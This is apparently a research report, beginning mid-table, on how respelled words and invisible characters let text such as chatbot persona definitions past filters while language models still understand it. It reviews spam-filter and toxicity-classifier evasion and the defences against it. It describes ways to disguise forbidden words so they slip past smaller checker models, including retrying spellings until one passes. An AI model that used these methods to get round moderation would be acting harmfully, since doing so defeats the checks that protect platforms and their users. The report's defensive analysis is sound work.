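| Llama3.1-70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

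DeepSeek-Reasoner's score fell by only 6 points on text with an invisible character after every ordinary one, even though half the characters were meaningless. It also did fairly well on programming problems, where its score fell from 60.8 to 52.6.

Within the Qwen3 family, the larger model did better on every version of the altered text. But size does not explain the differences between families. Llama3.1-70B has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-30B but solved far fewer problems with one character inserted. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may tolerate more alteration.

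Irregular insertions lowered scores more than regular ones. In the heaviest setting, Qwen3-30B solved 67 per cent of the problems when the inserted character was always the same, but only about 2 per cent when it came from the full set of 256. Varying the number of insertions also lowered scores. Qwen3-30B in thinking mode solved 57.5 per cent with exactly one character inserted each time, but 45.7 per cent when the researchers inserted zero, one or two at random, which averages one.

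The length of the text mattered too. Zhuo and colleagues put an irrelevant story about an arcade game before each maths problem. In normal text, the story had almost no effect. With one invisible character inserted throughout, the longest version of the story cut the score in thinking mode from 57.5 to 22.3 per cent.

Persona fields can be much longer than that story. A user who distorted every word of a 32,000-character definition this way might well leave the model unable to follow it. Altering only a few important words would do far less damage to the model's understanding and may be enough to get past a filter that looks for those words.

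### Split words and meaningless characters

The invisible characters make a text harder for models to read because they split every word into single letters and fill the text with meaningless tokens. To measure the effect of the splitting alone, Zhuo and colleagues gave the models the original problems with one token per character and no invisible characters inserted.

| Model | Normal tokens | One token per character |
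|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9 | 24.0 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 93.6 | 88.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 82.8 | 69.6 |

The larger models hardly needed whole-word tokens. Llama3.1-70B still solved 88.3 per cent of the problems without them, so the meaningless characters must have been mostly responsible for its score of 10 per cent in the earlier test.

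The smallest models lost a lot of accuracy from the splitting alone. Qwen3-0.6B lost more than half its score, and even it is larger than RoBERTa, whose two standard versions have about 125 million and 355 million parameters. The comparison is rough because solving maths problems is harder than flagging a forbidden word, but it suggests that a model small enough to filter text with little compute would have trouble joining letters back into words.

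Some combinations of characters can also make a much larger model fail. When the researchers inserted the visible letter A after each character, Qwen3-30B solved only 3.2 per cent of the problems, fewer than when they inserted two. The tokeniser had often joined the single As to the letters beside them. When the researchers forced it to use one token per character, this odd result disappeared.

### Does the model restore the text before answering?

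A person who received such a text might cross out the meaningless characters, copy the clean sentence and then answer it. Zhuo and colleagues investigated whether models do something similar, which they call explicit denoising. In implicit denoising, the model recovers the meaning internally, without first writing out a clean copy.

Qwen3-30B, running outside thinking mode, answered problems with one inserted character. In 22.4 per cent of its replies, it wrote out a correct clean version of the problem, and 93 per cent of those replies ended in the right answer. In another 44.9 per cent, the clean version contained mistakes, and 28 per cent of those replies were right. The remaining replies contained no clean version, and 33 per cent of them were right.

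These figures alone do not prove that writing out the problem helped, because a problem that is easy to read is easier both to restate and to solve. Changing the prompt gave better evidence. When the researchers told Qwen3-30B to remove the meaningless characters first, its score rose from 43.4 to 66.0 per cent. With one worked example, it reached 78.8 per cent. Llama3.1-70B improved from 10.0 to 50.8 per cent with an example, so it could recover much more of the text than it had at first.

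Other results indicate that implicit denoising happens too. Qwen3-30B wrote its clean version in whole words or parts of words, even when the worked example spelled everything letter by letter. Longer texts also caused it a lot of trouble, which should not have happened if it were following a simple rule such as skipping every second character. The researchers also found that some parts of Qwen3-14B attended mainly to the real characters. They consider implicit denoising the more likely mechanism but have not worked out in detail how it operates.

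If a model rewrites "cas1no" as "casino" in its reply, a filter on replies can match the normal word. But a third of Qwen3-30B's replies and 95 per cent of Llama3.1-70B's contained no restored version of the problem, so a service can't count on the model to restore a disguised instruction in its reply.

### The gap between the checker and the model

Services often use a much smaller model for the check than for the conversation. The larger model has usually learned from far more text and is better at working out what misspelled words mean, so a misspelled instruction can pass the check and still influence the chatbot.

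Model size is only part of the explanation. Zhao and colleagues found that, with one typing error for every ten words, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9 per cent of its score and the largest lost 3.7 per cent. But the Qwen models showed no such trend. The smallest and largest both lost 5.7 per cent, and the one in between lost 8.2 per cent.

Altıntaş and colleagues found an even weaker effect of model size. They trained three versions of a model, with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and tested them on many kinds of altered text, including typing errors, missing accents and unusual formatting. The models lost 26, 26 and 22 per cent of their accuracy. The largest model did better mainly on typing errors and similar noise, the changes that matter most here.

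The researchers concluded that the choice of tokeniser matters more than model size. They had also trained 14 models that were identical except for their tokenisers. One divided text into bytes, the small units in which computers store characters, so a changed letter affects only a byte or two and leaves the rest of the word intact. This model lost 4 per cent of its accuracy on English spelling and grammar errors, compared with an average of 11 per cent across all 14. However, dividing text into bytes produces many more tokens, which take more computation to process. A company that replaces its filter with a somewhat larger one may therefore gain little if the new filter still breaks altered words into misleading pieces.

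Large models also make mistakes as checkers. Wang and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on text with altered characters. Across all the tests, the models repeated only 75.7 per cent of the correct verdicts they had given on normal text, and the share of harmful texts they missed rose by 6.1 percentage points. Two human readers identified 99 per cent of the altered characters, even without seeing the surrounding text.

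None of this directly measures how often a chatbot obeys a misspelled instruction in a saved field. Zhuo and colleagues altered the maths problems but left the request to solve them in normal spelling, and Zhao and colleagues also kept typing errors out of the task instructions. But a model has to understand the details of a maths problem to solve it, so if it can solve one when half the characters are meaningless, it can very probably understand a persona field with one respelled word.

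A user has to change the text enough to get past the check, but not so much that the chatbot can no longer understand it. Two invisible characters after every ordinary one were too many for Qwen3-30B, but DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved most of the problems with three. As chatbots get better at understanding altered text, more spellings will pass the check and still be understood, unless the checks improve too.

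Users can also find a usable spelling by trial and error, since they can see whether the service accepts the text and then test how the chatbot behaves. If each new spelling independently has a 13 per cent chance of passing the check, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75 per cent. Real attempts would not be fully independent, because a filter that recognises one altered spelling may recognise similar ones. But a check that stops most single attempts can still fail against a persistent user if the service allows unlimited retries.

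## What did email spam filters learn about deliberate misspelling?

Email filters have dealt with deliberate misspelling since the early 2000s. Checking the enormous volume of spam takes a lot of resources, but that volume also gives filters plenty of evidence about new spellings. A chatbot service may never get that much evidence about a private persona, so only some of the methods that worked for email will work for personas.

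### From keyword rules to word scores

Early spam filters relied largely on keyword rules, which blocked, for example, any message containing the name of a popular drug or the words "free offer". Spammers soon began using misspellings like "FREEE Offer", according to MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003).

Paul Graham, a programmer, spent about six months writing rules of this kind. A rule that looked only for the word "click" caught 79.7 per cent of his spam, with a false alarm rate of 1.2 per cent. But the last few per cent of spam was very hard to recognise, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate mail. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), Graham proposed a filter that learns from examples instead. His program counted how often each word occurred in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, then used the counts to estimate the probability that a message containing that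 word was spam.

A simplified version of the score is

(spam messages with the word + 1) / (all messages with the word + 2).

Suppose a filter has learned from equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages.

| Word | Spam messages | Legitimate messages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| casino | 200 | 50 | 201/252 = 0.80 |
| cas1no | 40 | 0 | 41/42 = 0.98 |
| A spelling never seen before | 0 | 0 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

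The respelling gets a higher spam score than the normal word. Someone writing to a friend about a casino has no reason to put a digit in the word, so nearly everyone who does is a spammer. Graham predicted this in 2002, and *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) gives figures from his own filter. A plain drug name scored 0.9848 and a respelling of it 0.9998, which means odds of about 65 to 1 and 5,000 to 1 that the message was spam. He added that the gap would be smaller for most people, because much of his legitimate mail was about spam and often mentioned the drug.

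To judge a whole message, Graham's filter took the fifteen words with scores furthest from 0.5 and combined them:

P = p₁p₂…pₙ / (p₁p₂…pₙ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)).

If a message contains "casino" and one fairly innocent word that scores 0.3, the result is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 0.63. Replacing "casino" with "cas1no" raises the result to 0.95. Graham treated anything above 0.9 as spam, so his filter would block only the message with "cas1no".

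But a spelling nobody has used before adds no evidence, and the same message then scores 0.3. Graham's actual formula was slightly more lenient. It counted each occurrence in legitimate mail twice, ignored rare words and gave a new word a score of 0.4, because he thought an unfamiliar word was probably innocent.

Graham doubted this weakness would help spammers much, because a spammer would have to be the first to use nearly every misspelling in the message. Reusing an old one would only give the filter more evidence that it signals spam. Brian Hayes counted far fewer spellings in real junk email than were possible, which supports Graham's view. Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and flagged no legitimate ones, but he had trained and used it on only one person's mail.

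Graham later made his filter more sensitive to how people write a word. His first version gave every form of "free" the same score, 0.7602. *Better Bayesian Filtering* describes a newer version that gave "free!!" 0.9999 and plain "free" 0.6546. A filter that changes every word to its standard form before scoring loses this evidence unless it also scores the original text.

### Recovering the intended word

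A program can recognise a new respelling without any examples of it if it can work out which word the writer meant. Lee and Ng (2005), in *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, did this with a statistical method that was already common in speech recognition. A hidden Markov model treats the characters in the message as visible signs of a hidden sequence, in this case the letters the writer had in mind. It works like this:

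1. The program arranges a dictionary of 45,475 words as a tree, so that "casino", "castle" and "cash" share a branch until they diverge. Each letter on a branch is a possible hidden state.
2. From each letter, the writer normally moves on to the next one. Branches with words that are common in email are more probable. The writer may also stay on the same letter, which accounts for extra characters, or move on without typing anything, which accounts for missing ones.
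3. Each hidden letter has a probability of appearing as each visible character. A "1" is quite a likely way to write i, but an unlikely way to write o.
4. The program finds the most probable path through the tree for the whole line of text. It uses the Viterbi algorithm, which saves work by keeping only the best path to each state as it goes along.

Suppose a message contains "ch1ps", and the writer could have meant "chips" or "chops". If "chips" is three times as common as "chops", and people write 1 for i with probability 0.05 but for o with probability 0.001, then "chips" is 3 × 50 = 150 times as likely to be the intended word.

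Lee and Ng estimated the character probabilities from only 160 lines of spam, which they had corrected by hand. That was too little text to include every substitution, so the program also compared the shapes and sounds of characters. This let it identify "<" as a possible c even without an example of that substitution in the training text.

In a test on 606 other lines of real spam, the model recovered 796 of the 849 disguised words, or 93.8 per cent. For example, it turned "gre4t pr1ces" into "great prices". It did best when spammers had inserted extra characters (96 per cent) and worst when they had substituted one character for another (91 per cent).

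Judging by the reported totals, the model also altered about 5 per cent of the words that nobody had disguised, many of them because they were missing from its dictionary. It changed "corvette" to "corbett" and "fuki sushi" to "fujitsu hi". Lee and Ng then added a second part to spell out unknown words from common pairs of letters. With this addition, the model got 80 of 162 such words right, but its accuracy on disguised words fell to 92 per cent.

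They also tried the apparently easier task of detecting that a line had been disguised, without working out what it said. A classifier that used features such as word length and the number of symbols inside words was right 70 per cent of the time, and a version of the hidden Markov model was right 84 per cent of the time. Ordinary email often looks disguised too, because it is full of typing mistakes, emoticons and odd web addresses, and so would many persona fields.

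Speed was a bigger problem for email companies. The program processed 240 characters a second, and slides published by Virus Bulletin, which covers computer security, described it as accurate but too slow for a corporate spam filter. In 2007, *Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation*, by Lee, Jeong and Choi, proposed a version that grouped similar states together and so needed far fewer of them.

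### Padding with innocent words

Spammers could also leave the suspicious words unchanged and add innocent ones. In the simplified filter, adding five words that each score 0.3 is enough to bring the score of a message containing "cas1no" below 0.5.

How well adding words to spam works depends on which words are added. Lowd and Meek tested this in their 2005 paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, on two filters trained with 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers were already adding them. But adding 150 or fewer words that are common in normal writing and rare in spam got half of the previously blocked spam through either filter. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed no more than 30 words.

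Lowd and Meek then retrained the filters on 5,000 recent messages, giving them extra weight; the spam among them contained padding. Before retraining, padding had let through between 63 and nearly 100 per cent of the spam each filter had previously blocked. Afterwards, the filters blocked almost exactly as much spam as they had originally, and in most cases slightly more. The innocent words used as padding had become signs of spam, much as the misspellings had in Graham's filter.

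However, the test padding came from the same word list as the padding in the new training messages, so a spammer with a different list might succeed again until the next retraining. Lowd and Meek say they "assume (and hope!)" that a company can retrain its filter faster than spammers can find new words. Retraining also has a risk. Blaine Nelson and his co-authors showed that messages sent to mislead a filter can mistrain it if it learns from incoming mail.

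### RETVec

Word scores and hidden Markov models both start from words, but some developers tried working with characters instead. Virus Bulletin's *Fighting spam with data compression models* (2006) describes a filter built on a compression program that predicts each character from the ones before it. Its developers entered it in a public comparison of spam filters in 2005.

Google later used a neural network for a similar purpose in Gmail. In *RETVec*, Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a small program that replaces the tokeniser in a text classifier. It turns each word into a list of 256 numbers, and gives a misspelled word nearly the same numbers as the correct spelling.

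The program first writes each character's code point as 24 binary digits. It allows up to 16 characters per word, so every word becomes 384 binary digits. The letter i has code point 105 and the digit 1 has 49, which differ in three binary digits, so "casino" and "cas1no" share 381 of their 384 digits. The program has no fixed vocabulary, so it never has to break "cas1no" into misleading pieces such as "cas" and "no".

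This encoding alone does not deal with every change. If someone leaves out the second letter of "casino", all the later letters move one place to the left and most of the digits no longer line up. Look-alike letters can also have very different code points. RETVec therefore passes the digits through a small neural network with 230,000 parameters, which Google trained as follows:

1. The researchers collected 88.8 million distinct words from web pages in 157 languages and added 10 per cent more made of random characters.
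2. They made 20 copies of each and altered 16 of them by deleting, inserting, replacing or swapping characters, up to a quarter of the word's length.
3. During training, the network received two versions of each word together. The training adjusted it to give versions of the same word similar numbers and different words dissimilar ones.

A gambling filter that uses RETVec can therefore learn from normally spelled examples and still recognise many altered spellings of the same words, so nobody has to find and label the altered spellings first.

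RETVec gives only partial protection. Bursztein and colleagues trained small classifiers to sort news articles by topic, then used three automatic methods to alter characters until a classifier made a mistake. The alterations succeeded 71.3 per cent of the time against classifiers using SentencePiece, a common tokeniser, and 44.8 per cent of the time against those using RETVec. RETVec was weakest against missing letters, probably because a missing letter shifts every character after it.

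### What changed in Gmail

Google (2023) said that using RETVec in Gmail had improved the spam detection rate by 38 per cent, reduced the false alarm rate by 19.4 per cent and cut the use of its specialised AI chips by 83 per cent.

A filter that already catches nearly all spam can hardly raise its detection rate by 38 per cent. Bursztein and colleagues describe what appears to be the same improvement more precisely. With the false alarm rate held at 0.80 per cent, the model caught about half a percentage point more spam, which was 38 per cent of what the older version had missed. These figures imply the catch rate rose from about 98.7 to 99.2 per cent, so the model would miss roughly 830 of every 100,000 spam messages instead of 1,340.

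That is still a big improvement at Gmail's scale. The researchers changed only the tokeniser, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from misspelled words, because RETVec also did better on ordinary text in several languages. The 19.4 per cent reduction in false alarms is also relative, and Google did not give the starting rate.

Google archived RETVec's public code in 2025 and no longer actively maintains it, according to the project's directory page on Ecosyste.ms (*RETVec*). Google may well still use its own version in Gmail. *RETSim* (Zhang, Vallis and colleagues, 2024) describes a small model from the same team that applies the idea to longer texts. The model recognises near-copies of a text despite typing errors and other edits, and it grouped related spam messages more accurately than earlier methods.

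Gmail has since added a large language model trained on spam, phishing and malware. The model blocks 20 per cent more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times as much user-reported spam each day, according to *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024). Gmail already claimed to block more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware, so the 20 per cent figure presumably doesn't cover all spam.

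*VBSF* (2025) presents a filter that reads an email as it appears on the screen, so that faint or tiny text cannot mislead it. This suits email because a person has to read the message, but it suits persona fields less well because the language model receives the underlying characters. A check of only the displayed text would read a Cyrillic "а" as the Latin "a" it resembles, but could miss an instruction in invisible characters that the model might still follow.

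### Which methods work for saved personas

Graham's method needs repeated examples of a spelling, and somebody has to label them. With the simplified formula, a new spelling's spam probability rises from 0.50 to 0.67 after one labelled spam message and to 0.92 after ten. A large email provider can collect ten examples very quickly, because spammers send the same message to many people who don't want it. In *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, Kumaran calls user feedback "key" to Gmail's filtering.

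A private persona may exist in only one copy, read only by the person who wrote it. If that person invents a spelling of "casino" that the check misses, nobody reports it and the spelling's score stays at 0.50. Public characters are a little more like email because visitors can report them, but visitors who went looking for a casino character may not want to.

Spammers also need many messages to get through, because few people reply. Graham put the response to spam at no more than 15 replies per million messages. If a filter stops 99 per cent of a million messages, the 10,000 that get through will bring at most 0.15 replies on average, which may not be worth the trouble. Someone saving a persona needs to get past the check only once, so the same catch rate may barely inconvenience them.

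Graham also expected filters to force spammers into bland language that would sell less. He thought the one trick likely to work was rewriting a message in neutral words, but in 2003 he wrote, "It would take AI to do that." Today a user can have a chatbot reword a persona in seconds, and the text doesn't need to excite anyone because it is written for a language model.

Email filters also take the sender into account. Gmail checks the internet address and domain a message comes from and whether a bulk sender has proved its identity. In September 2026 it began letting political committees avoid its usual spam filtering if they verify themselves and keep their spam rate below 0.3 per cent (Horne, 2026, *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political fundraising emails*). A chatbot service could similarly look more closely at accounts that have had several personas rejected or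 removed, but this would not help with a new account that saves a single persona.

Checking for near-copies would be useful on public platforms. A tool like RETSim could compare each new chatbot with those the service has removed, and would probably detect one recreated with a single word missing from its name. A persona written from scratch would have no removed original for the tool to match it to.

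Methods that recover or recognise a respelled word are a better fit because they can work on the first copy. Lee and Ng needed only 160 corrected lines, and Google could generate RETVec's misspellings automatically. A chatbot service could add pairs of rejected and respelled texts from its own records, after staff removed pairs in which the user had only corrected a mistake.

Slow methods are also more practical for saved text. Lee and Ng's program ran at 240 characters a second on computers from 2005, so it would take a little over two minutes to process a 32,000-character definition. That would be too slow for millions of emails, but a service needs to check a definition only when the author edits it.

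Invented names are a more serious difficulty. A program that changes "corvette" to "corbett" will do worse on fantasy characters, because their names and places aren't in any dictionary. If it changed a wizard's name from "Casinor" to "casino", the service could block an innocent persona. Lee and Ng saw no case in which their program turned an innocent unknown word into a spam word, but they tested it on spam rather than fiction. A service should therefore use the corrected text only for checking, and look at the surrounding words before it rejects anything.

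Long persona fields can also hide a short violation without deliberate padding. If a definition mostly describes a ship's captain and her crew, two sentences about free chips make up very little of it. A filter that scores the whole field at once may miss them for the same reason that padding worked against email filters. Graham suggested checking whether the suspicious words in a message occur close together. For a long definition, a service could score each paragraph separately and act on the highest score, although more scores mean more chances of a false alarm.

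False alarms matter more when checking AI characters than when filtering email, because violations are rarer. If half of all emails were spam, a filter with the catch rate and false alarm rate of Gmail's model would be wrong in fewer than 1 per cent of its flags. If the same filter checked new AI characters and one in 100 promoted gambling, 44 per cent of its flags would be wrong.

A service has more time to check saved text. Graham recommended filtering mail when the user opens it rather than when it arrives, because thousands of other people may have received the same spam in the meantime. Rechecking old personas after each filter update would help in a similar way.

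## How badly do toxicity classifiers fail on altered spelling, and what repaired them?

People usually write each abusive comment afresh, as they do a persona, whereas spam often arrives in thousands of copies. Researchers have tested toxicity classifiers on altered spelling since 2017. The early classifiers failed badly. Later ones do much better, but mainly on the kinds of alteration in their training text.

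### Perspective in 2017 and 2018

Many of the tests used Perspective, a free service launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. A website sends it a comment and receives a toxicity score, which is meant to show how likely the comment is to make people leave a discussion. Jigsaw trained the first version on comments rated by panels of ten people.

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017), Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues altered the insulting words in nine toxic sentences that Perspective's website offered as examples. They doubled a letter, swapped two letters, or inserted dots or spaces. The sentences' toxicity scores fell from between 79 and 91 per cent to between 2 and 20 per cent, about the same as harmless text.

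The researchers tried alterations until they found ones that worked, so the experiment shows what a persistent user could achieve, not how often an ordinary typo evades detection. Perspective handled random misspellings somewhat better. But an alteration that worked in one sentence was likely to work in others, so a user could save successful spellings and reuse them.

A year later, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues retested the same altered sentences on Perspective for *All You Need is "Love"* (2018). The average toxicity score had risen from 14 to 72 per cent. Jigsaw had evidently updated Perspective, though it may have dealt only with the kinds of misspelling that Hosseini and colleagues had published. Gröndahl and colleagues still got all nine sentences below 40 per cent, which Perspective labelled as unlikely to be toxic, by combining two other changes.

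### Words compared with characters

Gröndahl and colleagues' main experiment tested seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier research, five of which worked with whole words. A whole-word classifier takes its vocabulary from its training text and replaces any word outside it with the same "unknown" marker, so "cas1no" and a misspelled "garden" become identical inputs.

The other two used sequences of one to five characters. The word "casino" contains 20 such sequences, from single letters up to "casin" and "asino". Nine of them survive in "cas1no", so the classifier can still recognise parts of the word even if that spelling wasn't in its training text.

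The researchers altered only the hateful texts in each test set. The table gives the F1 scores for hate speech, where 1 is perfect.

| Change to the hateful texts | Two character-based classifiers | Five word-based classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.43–0.76 |
| Two letters swapped within a word | 0.55–0.60 | 0.23–0.40 |
| Digits in place of letters | 0.59–0.61 | 0.00–0.19 |
| A space inserted within words | 0.75 | 0.04–0.43 |
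| All spaces removed | 0.54–0.56 | 0.00–0.01 |
| 10 to 50 common words added | 0.48–0.50 | 0.04–0.64 |

On normal text, character-based classifiers scored about as well as the other designs on three datasets and up to 0.07 lower on the fourth when all were trained and tested on the same data. They also did better on alterations that nobody had deliberately added to their training text, though they still missed a lot.

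Unfamiliar kinds of text caused at least as much trouble as unfamiliar spelling. One character-based classifier's average score across hateful and ordinary text was 0.86 on Wikipedia comments like those it was trained on, but between 0.24 and 0.50 on three collections of tweets. A classifier trained on comments may therefore be less accurate on persona fields, even when every word is spelled correctly.

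### HateCheck's spelling tests

A classifier's overall score can hide a weakness in one area, so *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) uses 29 separate tests for hate-speech classifiers, five of them about spelling. It reports results for Perspective, tested in December 2020, and for two versions of BERT, each trained on a different collection of tweets. Every statement in the spelling tests is hateful, so the percentages below show how many each classifier caught. The last row combines the 13 tests of hateful statements in normal spelling.

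| Spelling | Perspective | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 89% | 70% | 59% |
| Letters missing | 74% | 59% | 48% |
| Spaces missing between words | 80% | 68% | 51% |
| Spaces added between letters | 74% | 44% | 38% |
| Digits in place of letters | 68% | 48% | 44% |
| Normal spelling | 95% | 83% | 73% |

Perspective missed about 5 per cent of the normally spelled hateful statements and 32 per cent of those with digits in place of letters. It did far better than in 2017, but altered spelling still helped hateful statements get past it. A fourth classifier, the commercial product SiftNinja, caught only 9 per cent of the hateful statements overall, so its results are of little use for judging the effect of altered spelling.

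Perspective had a high catch rate, but it also wrongly flagged many of the harmless statements, which the researchers had written to resemble the hateful ones. It flagged 96 per cent of those that negated a hateful idea, such as a statement that no member of a group deserves to die. Hosseini and colleagues had seen the same problem in 2017, when all nine of their sentences still scored 65 per cent or higher for toxicity after "not" was added.

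A gambling filter with this weakness would flag a persona whose instructions say never to recommend a casino. Training it to recognise "cas1no" would not fix this, because the filter misinterprets the word even when it is spelled correctly.

### The respellings people actually write

Researchers usually generate misspellings with a program, but people have their own ways of respelling words. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected more than 600,000 respellings from over 18 million sentences, including tweets, Wikipedia comments and search queries.

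A program found the altered spellings mainly by sound. It gives each word a code that keeps the first letter or two, drops the other vowels and turns the consonants into digits. It also treats look-alike characters, such as zero and o, as the same. "Casino", "casinno" and "caseno" would all share a code. The program then keeps only the words that differ by no more than a few letters, which removes most unrelated words that happen to sound similar.

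People often repeated letters, put hyphens inside words, or capitalised part of a word to bring out a second meaning. Programs often produced different spellings. TextBugger, which imitates typing errors, produced 244 versions of five common offensive words, and at least 50 Reddit users had written 126 of them. When it was given about 3,000 offensive words, only 7 per cent of the spellings it produced appeared in a collection of 34 million news comments. Two programs that relied on accents and look-alike letters did even worse.

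A filter can therefore do well on a generated test and still miss spellings that are common online. In persona fields, a filter that catches common online spellings may also miss generated ones. A person who respells a word in a comment wants other people to read it easily, but someone writing for a language model can use a spelling that looks odd to people, or have a program produce it.

Le and colleagues also tested Perspective on 200 toxic comments. It correctly labelled about 95 per cent of them in normal spelling, 90 per cent when a quarter of the words were replaced with randomly chosen human respellings, and 82 per cent when half were. When a program chose the most damaging respellings, including some machine-made ones, Perspective correctly labelled only 12 per cent. The choice of spelling evidently mattered much more than the number of altered words.

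*NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023) later introduced a test set of respellings written by real users and found that they could still mislead BERT, RoBERTa and Perspective.

### Training on altered examples

The most direct repair is adversarial training, in which developers add altered copies of the training examples and keep the original labels. If "free casino chips" is labelled as gambling, they add "free cas1no chips" with the same label. They should also add altered copies of acceptable personas. Otherwise the classifier may treat misspelling itself as a sign of gambling and flag people who type badly.

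Gröndahl and colleagues trained all seven of their classifiers on altered text. For the word-based classifiers, scores on texts with digits in place of letters rose from 0.00–0.19 to 0.33–0.77, and most came close to their original scores or slightly exceeded them. The digit substitutions always followed the same rule, so the training text contained many of the exact spellings in the test. Swapped letters vary more, and training usually improved those scores less. Training did almost nothing for word-based classifiers when all the spaces were missing, because each text became one long word that was unlikely to occur again.

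Le and colleagues provide some evidence of what happens when users switch to a kind of alteration that the developers did not include, which none of those results shows. They retrained BERT on human respellings from news comments, kept separate from the collection used in the test. They also built a classifier that received only the sound code of each word. The table shows how often a program could find respellings that made each classifier accept a toxic text it had previously caught, with one figure for general toxic comments and one for cyberbullying.

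| Classifier | Human respellings | Human and machine-made respellings |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72%, 71% | 82%, 88% |
| BERT retrained on human respellings | 41%, 35% | 72%, 67% |
| Sound-based classifier | 14%, 15% | 86%, 92% |

Retraining roughly halved the program's success rate with human respellings, even though the exact spellings came from a different source. Most of that protection disappeared once the program could also use machine-made typing errors. The sound-based classifier was the best of the three against human respellings but no better than ordinary BERT against typing errors, because these often change how a word sounds.

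A company that tested only on human respellings would have chosen the sound-based classifier. Developers should therefore reserve at least one whole type of alteration for testing only.

### Classifiers that read bytes

Jigsaw's later approach was to change how the classifier reads text. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a model that starts from bytes. Like RETVec in Gmail, it has no fixed vocabulary. It works roughly as follows:

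1. The model looks up a list of numbers for each byte. An ordinary English letter takes up one byte.
2. At each position, it considers blocks of one, two, three and four bytes.
3. It scores the blocks and blends them, giving more weight to those with higher scores. It learns how to do this during training.
4. It averages neighbouring positions to halve the length of the sequence, which saves computing, and then processes the result much as other language models do.

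The model can therefore adjust how it groups letters as it learns from new examples.

The researchers tested the classifiers on English news-site comments in which they had replaced letters with digits, symbols or similar-looking strings, and sometimes left out vowels. They altered between 0 and 50 per cent of the letters. None of the classifiers had been specially trained on these alterations. The byte-based model did better than the older Perspective model and two token-based models at every level above zero, but all of them got worse as more letters were altered.

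The researchers then trained two of the models on comments with 30 per cent of the letters altered. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, where 50 per cent is no better than guessing. The byte-based model reached 86.0 per cent, matching its score on normal text. A somewhat larger token-based model reached 84.5 per cent, about 2 points below its score on normal text. The alterations came from one list of substitutions, so the byte-based model may not recover fully on other kinds.

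The byte-based model did slightly worse on normal English. On comments sent to Perspective, its AUC was 97.7 per cent, compared with 98.2 for a BERT-style model more than twice its size that Jigsaw had built specially for comments. Averaged over 12 languages, the byte-based model was ahead by 91.0 to 84.0. After further training on abuse that used emoji, it classified 90 per cent of test statements correctly, compared with 86 per cent for the smaller token-based model.

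In December 2021, Jigsaw began using a larger version of Perspective for ten languages or varieties, including Arabic, Korean and Chinese. English stayed on the older system at first, with the new model available as an experimental option. The English results from HateCheck therefore come from an earlier version of Perspective.

### Korean and Chinese

Other writing systems allow alterations that have no close English equivalent. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the spelling tests to ten languages and needed new ones for Arabic and Mandarin.

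Each written Korean syllable is a block of several letters, so a writer can change one part and keep a similar sound. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) derives rules from disguised text on sites such as Agoda and Google Maps. The rules replace letters with ones that sound or look similar, switch to another script, reorder syllables or insert symbols. Each altered sentence in the paper's dataset combines two to four of these methods.

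They trained a multilingual toxicity classifier on different versions of the same sentences. The table shows its F1 scores as percentages.

| Further training | Normal test sentences | Altered test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 56.8 |
| Normal sentences | 95.1 | 53.7 |
| Altered sentences | 96.3 | 89.6 |
| Both | 96.2 | 88.1 |

Training on normal sentences raised the score on normal text by 16 points but slightly lowered it on altered text. A company that tested only normal spelling would have thought its filter had greatly improved. Training on altered sentences raised both scores in this experiment. It also raised two other classifiers' scores on altered text, by 6 and 15 points compared with training on normal sentences. However, the same rules produced the training and test sentences, so the gains might be much smaller on words disguised in new ways.

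Many Chinese words sound alike, so writers can replace a word with a homophone. For example, the words for "tragedy" and "cups" are both pronounced *bēijù* but have no characters in common. Reading individual characters or bytes does not help much, because almost nothing of the original word is left. The classifier needs pronunciation data or has to infer the meaning from the rest of the sentence. *ToxiCloakCN* (Lee et al., 2024) tested large language models on offensive Chinese text in which homophones or emoji replaced some of the words, and reported large drops in performance.

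Writers can also split a Chinese character into its parts. For example, 加 ("add") consists of 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth"), and a reader who sees the two side by side can usually put them back together. In the tests of 12 language models described earlier, Wang and colleagues compared this with using similar-looking symbols from other scripts. In ordinary text input, the models kept 84 per cent of their correct verdicts when characters were split and 76 per cent when the parts came from another script.

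Warning the models about disguised characters raised those figures by only 1 to 1.5 points. Giving them a picture of the text helped with the foreign symbols but made split characters harder. Altered text also increased false alarms by 4.7 percentage points overall. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the human annotators often disagreed about the labels before reviewing them together.

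Neither the Korean experiment nor this Chinese one included purpose-built guardrail models such as Llama Guard. Their developers may have trained them on altered spelling, but a buyer would need to test how well a model handles such spelling in each language the buyer plans to support.

### Perspective's closure

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will run only until 31 December 2026 and that the company will not directly help users move to another service. *Bye Bye Perspective API*, by Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), reports that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

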